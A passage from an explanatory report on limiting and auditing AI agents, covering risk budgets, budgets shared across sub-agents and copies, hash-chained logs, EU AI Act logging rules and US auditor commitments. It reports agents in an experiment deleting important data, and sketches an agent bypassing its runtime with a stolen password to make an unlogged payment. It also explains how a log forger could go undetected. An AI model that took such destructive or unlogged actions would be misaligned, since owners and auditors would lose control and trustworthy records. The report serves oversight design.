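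The design handles rare disasters better than a fixed 5 percent level for each action. It sets an allowed chance that losses will exceed the reserves at any point in a series of actions, and divides that chance among them. If the allowed chance is 5 percent and there are 50 actions, each gets 0.1 percent. An action with a 4 percent chance of losing $1 million then needs the full $1 million in reserve. The protection depends on how accurate the estimates are, and longer series generally need larger reserves per action.

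Chen's database experiment shows a problem with any budget of this kind. It ran the same 360 series of proposals, drawn from three AI models, under budgets of different sizes. With a budget of 6,250 units, no agent deleted anything important and the average loss was $227. With 6,500 units, 53 percent of the runs included a destructive action and the average loss rose to $947, because one deletion needed a reserve of about 6,400 units and only the larger budget allowed it. Without any control, the models lost between $988 and $1,226 on average. A budget suits losses that the owner is prepared to bear, but an action that nobody should take without approval needs a separate rule that applies however much budget is left.

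Reading data uses none of Chen's main budget. Chen counts reads separately but leaves the question of how to account for privacy in the budget to later work. The database experiment gave each run its own budget, so it does not test how the system would handle many agents sharing one.

### Sub-agents, copies and new accounts

A truck driver's hours still count toward the limit when the driver changes employers, because fatigue carries over. The owner of AI agents bears the combined risk of everything they do, so the cap should apply to all the owner's agents together.

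Suppose an agent may take 1,000 actions and start three helpers, each of which may start three more. If every agent has its own budget of 1,000 actions, the 13 of them can take 13,000. The total stays within 1,000 if they all share one budget, or if each agent gives its helpers part of its own.

Copies of an agent need stricter treatment than additional truck drivers. The hours rules do not limit how many drivers a carrier employs, since each driver gets tired separately. But a company can start a thousand copies of an agent within moments, and all share the same faults. If each copy had a fresh budget, the copies' total activity would be limited only by how much computing the owner was willing to pay for.

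Sharing one account creates a different risk, because a single runaway agent could use it up. In Mohammadi's simulation, when a rogue workflow drew on the same budget, another workflow completed only 48 percent of its work. Giving workflows their own budgets within the company's, set at 60 percent of the total, raised that figure to 89 percent.

An owner who opens a second account to get a second budget is doing what the carrier did when it altered one digit of a driver's licence number. To prevent this, whoever keeps the count has to link each account to a verified person or company. Even then, an owner who uses agents from two developers is like a driver with two employers, because each developer sees only its own agent's work. The owner can combine the two counts, and a bank or a cloud provider could check part of the total.

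Some risks also span many owners. If a thousand companies use the same model, each with a limit of $250,000, a fault that affects them all could cost $250 million without any company exceeding its limit. The model's developer is best placed to foresee this, and would need a cap or an alarm that covers all its customers together.

### A log that shows later changes

A company might want to alter its agents' log after something goes wrong. To make such changes visible, engineers can give each entry a hash, a short value computed from the entry and the previous hash. Changing an entry then changes its hash and every hash after it.

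Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so the table uses a toy rule. It multiplies the previous value by 10, adds the new payment, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The starting value is 0, and the agent makes three payments.

| Entry | Original payment | Original value | Payment after tampering | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 20 | $20 | 20 |
| 2 | $45 | 51 | $5 | 11 |
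| 3 | $30 | 55 | $30 | 43 |

If somebody changes the $45 payment to $5 but leaves the values alone, an auditor who recalculates the values will find a mismatch. A more careful forger recalculates the values too, which produces a consistent log ending in 43. Only someone who kept the original final value of 55 can then detect the change. That person would also notice if the forger had deleted the last payment, because the log would end in 51.

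Another weakness of the toy rule is that replacing $45 with $142 also gives 51. With a standard hash such as SHA-256, which has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

The operator therefore has to send the latest hash to an outside party regularly. If it sends one every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of the log. The outside party does not need to see the log, so customers' data can stay private. An ELD's check values offer much less protection because a supplier can recalculate them.

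A hash chain protects only what somebody has entered in the log, and an entry that was false from the start also gets a valid hash. If the agent bypasses the runtime and makes a fourth payment with a stolen password, the log still lists three payments and still ends in 55. To find the missing payment, an auditor has to compare the log with the bank's records. Chen's design gives the agent no passwords, which makes the runtime harder to bypass. The agent can only propose an action, and the runtime issues a permission valid for that action alone. Chen acknowledges that this offers no protection if somebody steals the credentials or takes over the software that carries out the actions.

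### What EU law requires

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify dangerous situations and monitor how the systems work in use. The system's supplier must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

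These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems with a use on the Act's high-risk list, which includes hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices

Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By then, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

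Whether an agent needs a log under these rules depends on its use, not on how long it works or how many actions it takes, so a coding agent that runs for a week is not high-risk for that reason alone. Article 12 does not require a running total, a hash chain or a copy outside the company. It lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, where the contents include when each use began and ended and who verified the result.

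In this respect the Act is closer to the ELD rules than to the tachograph, because companies hold their own logs and officials can ask for them. Where one company develops both a model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office is generally in charge. The office can inspect the company's premises, copy its data, appoint independent auditors and order it to preserve records, but it cannot recover events that the company never logged. A company that refuses an inspection may have to pay up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

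### Outside auditors in December 2026

In the United States, outside auditing of the largest AI developers depends on a voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed up to internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

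The companies choose their own auditors, whereas a public authority approves a tachograph. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House wants controls to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor cannot check that without a reliable record of what the models accessed, yet none of the commitments with deadlines mentions access to agents' logs.

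*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Investigators in such cases have to rely largely on records that the companies made and kept. Companies could make future records easier to trust by sending hashes of their agents' logs to an outside party as the agents work, because a hash sent after an incident cannot show whether someone had already changed the log.
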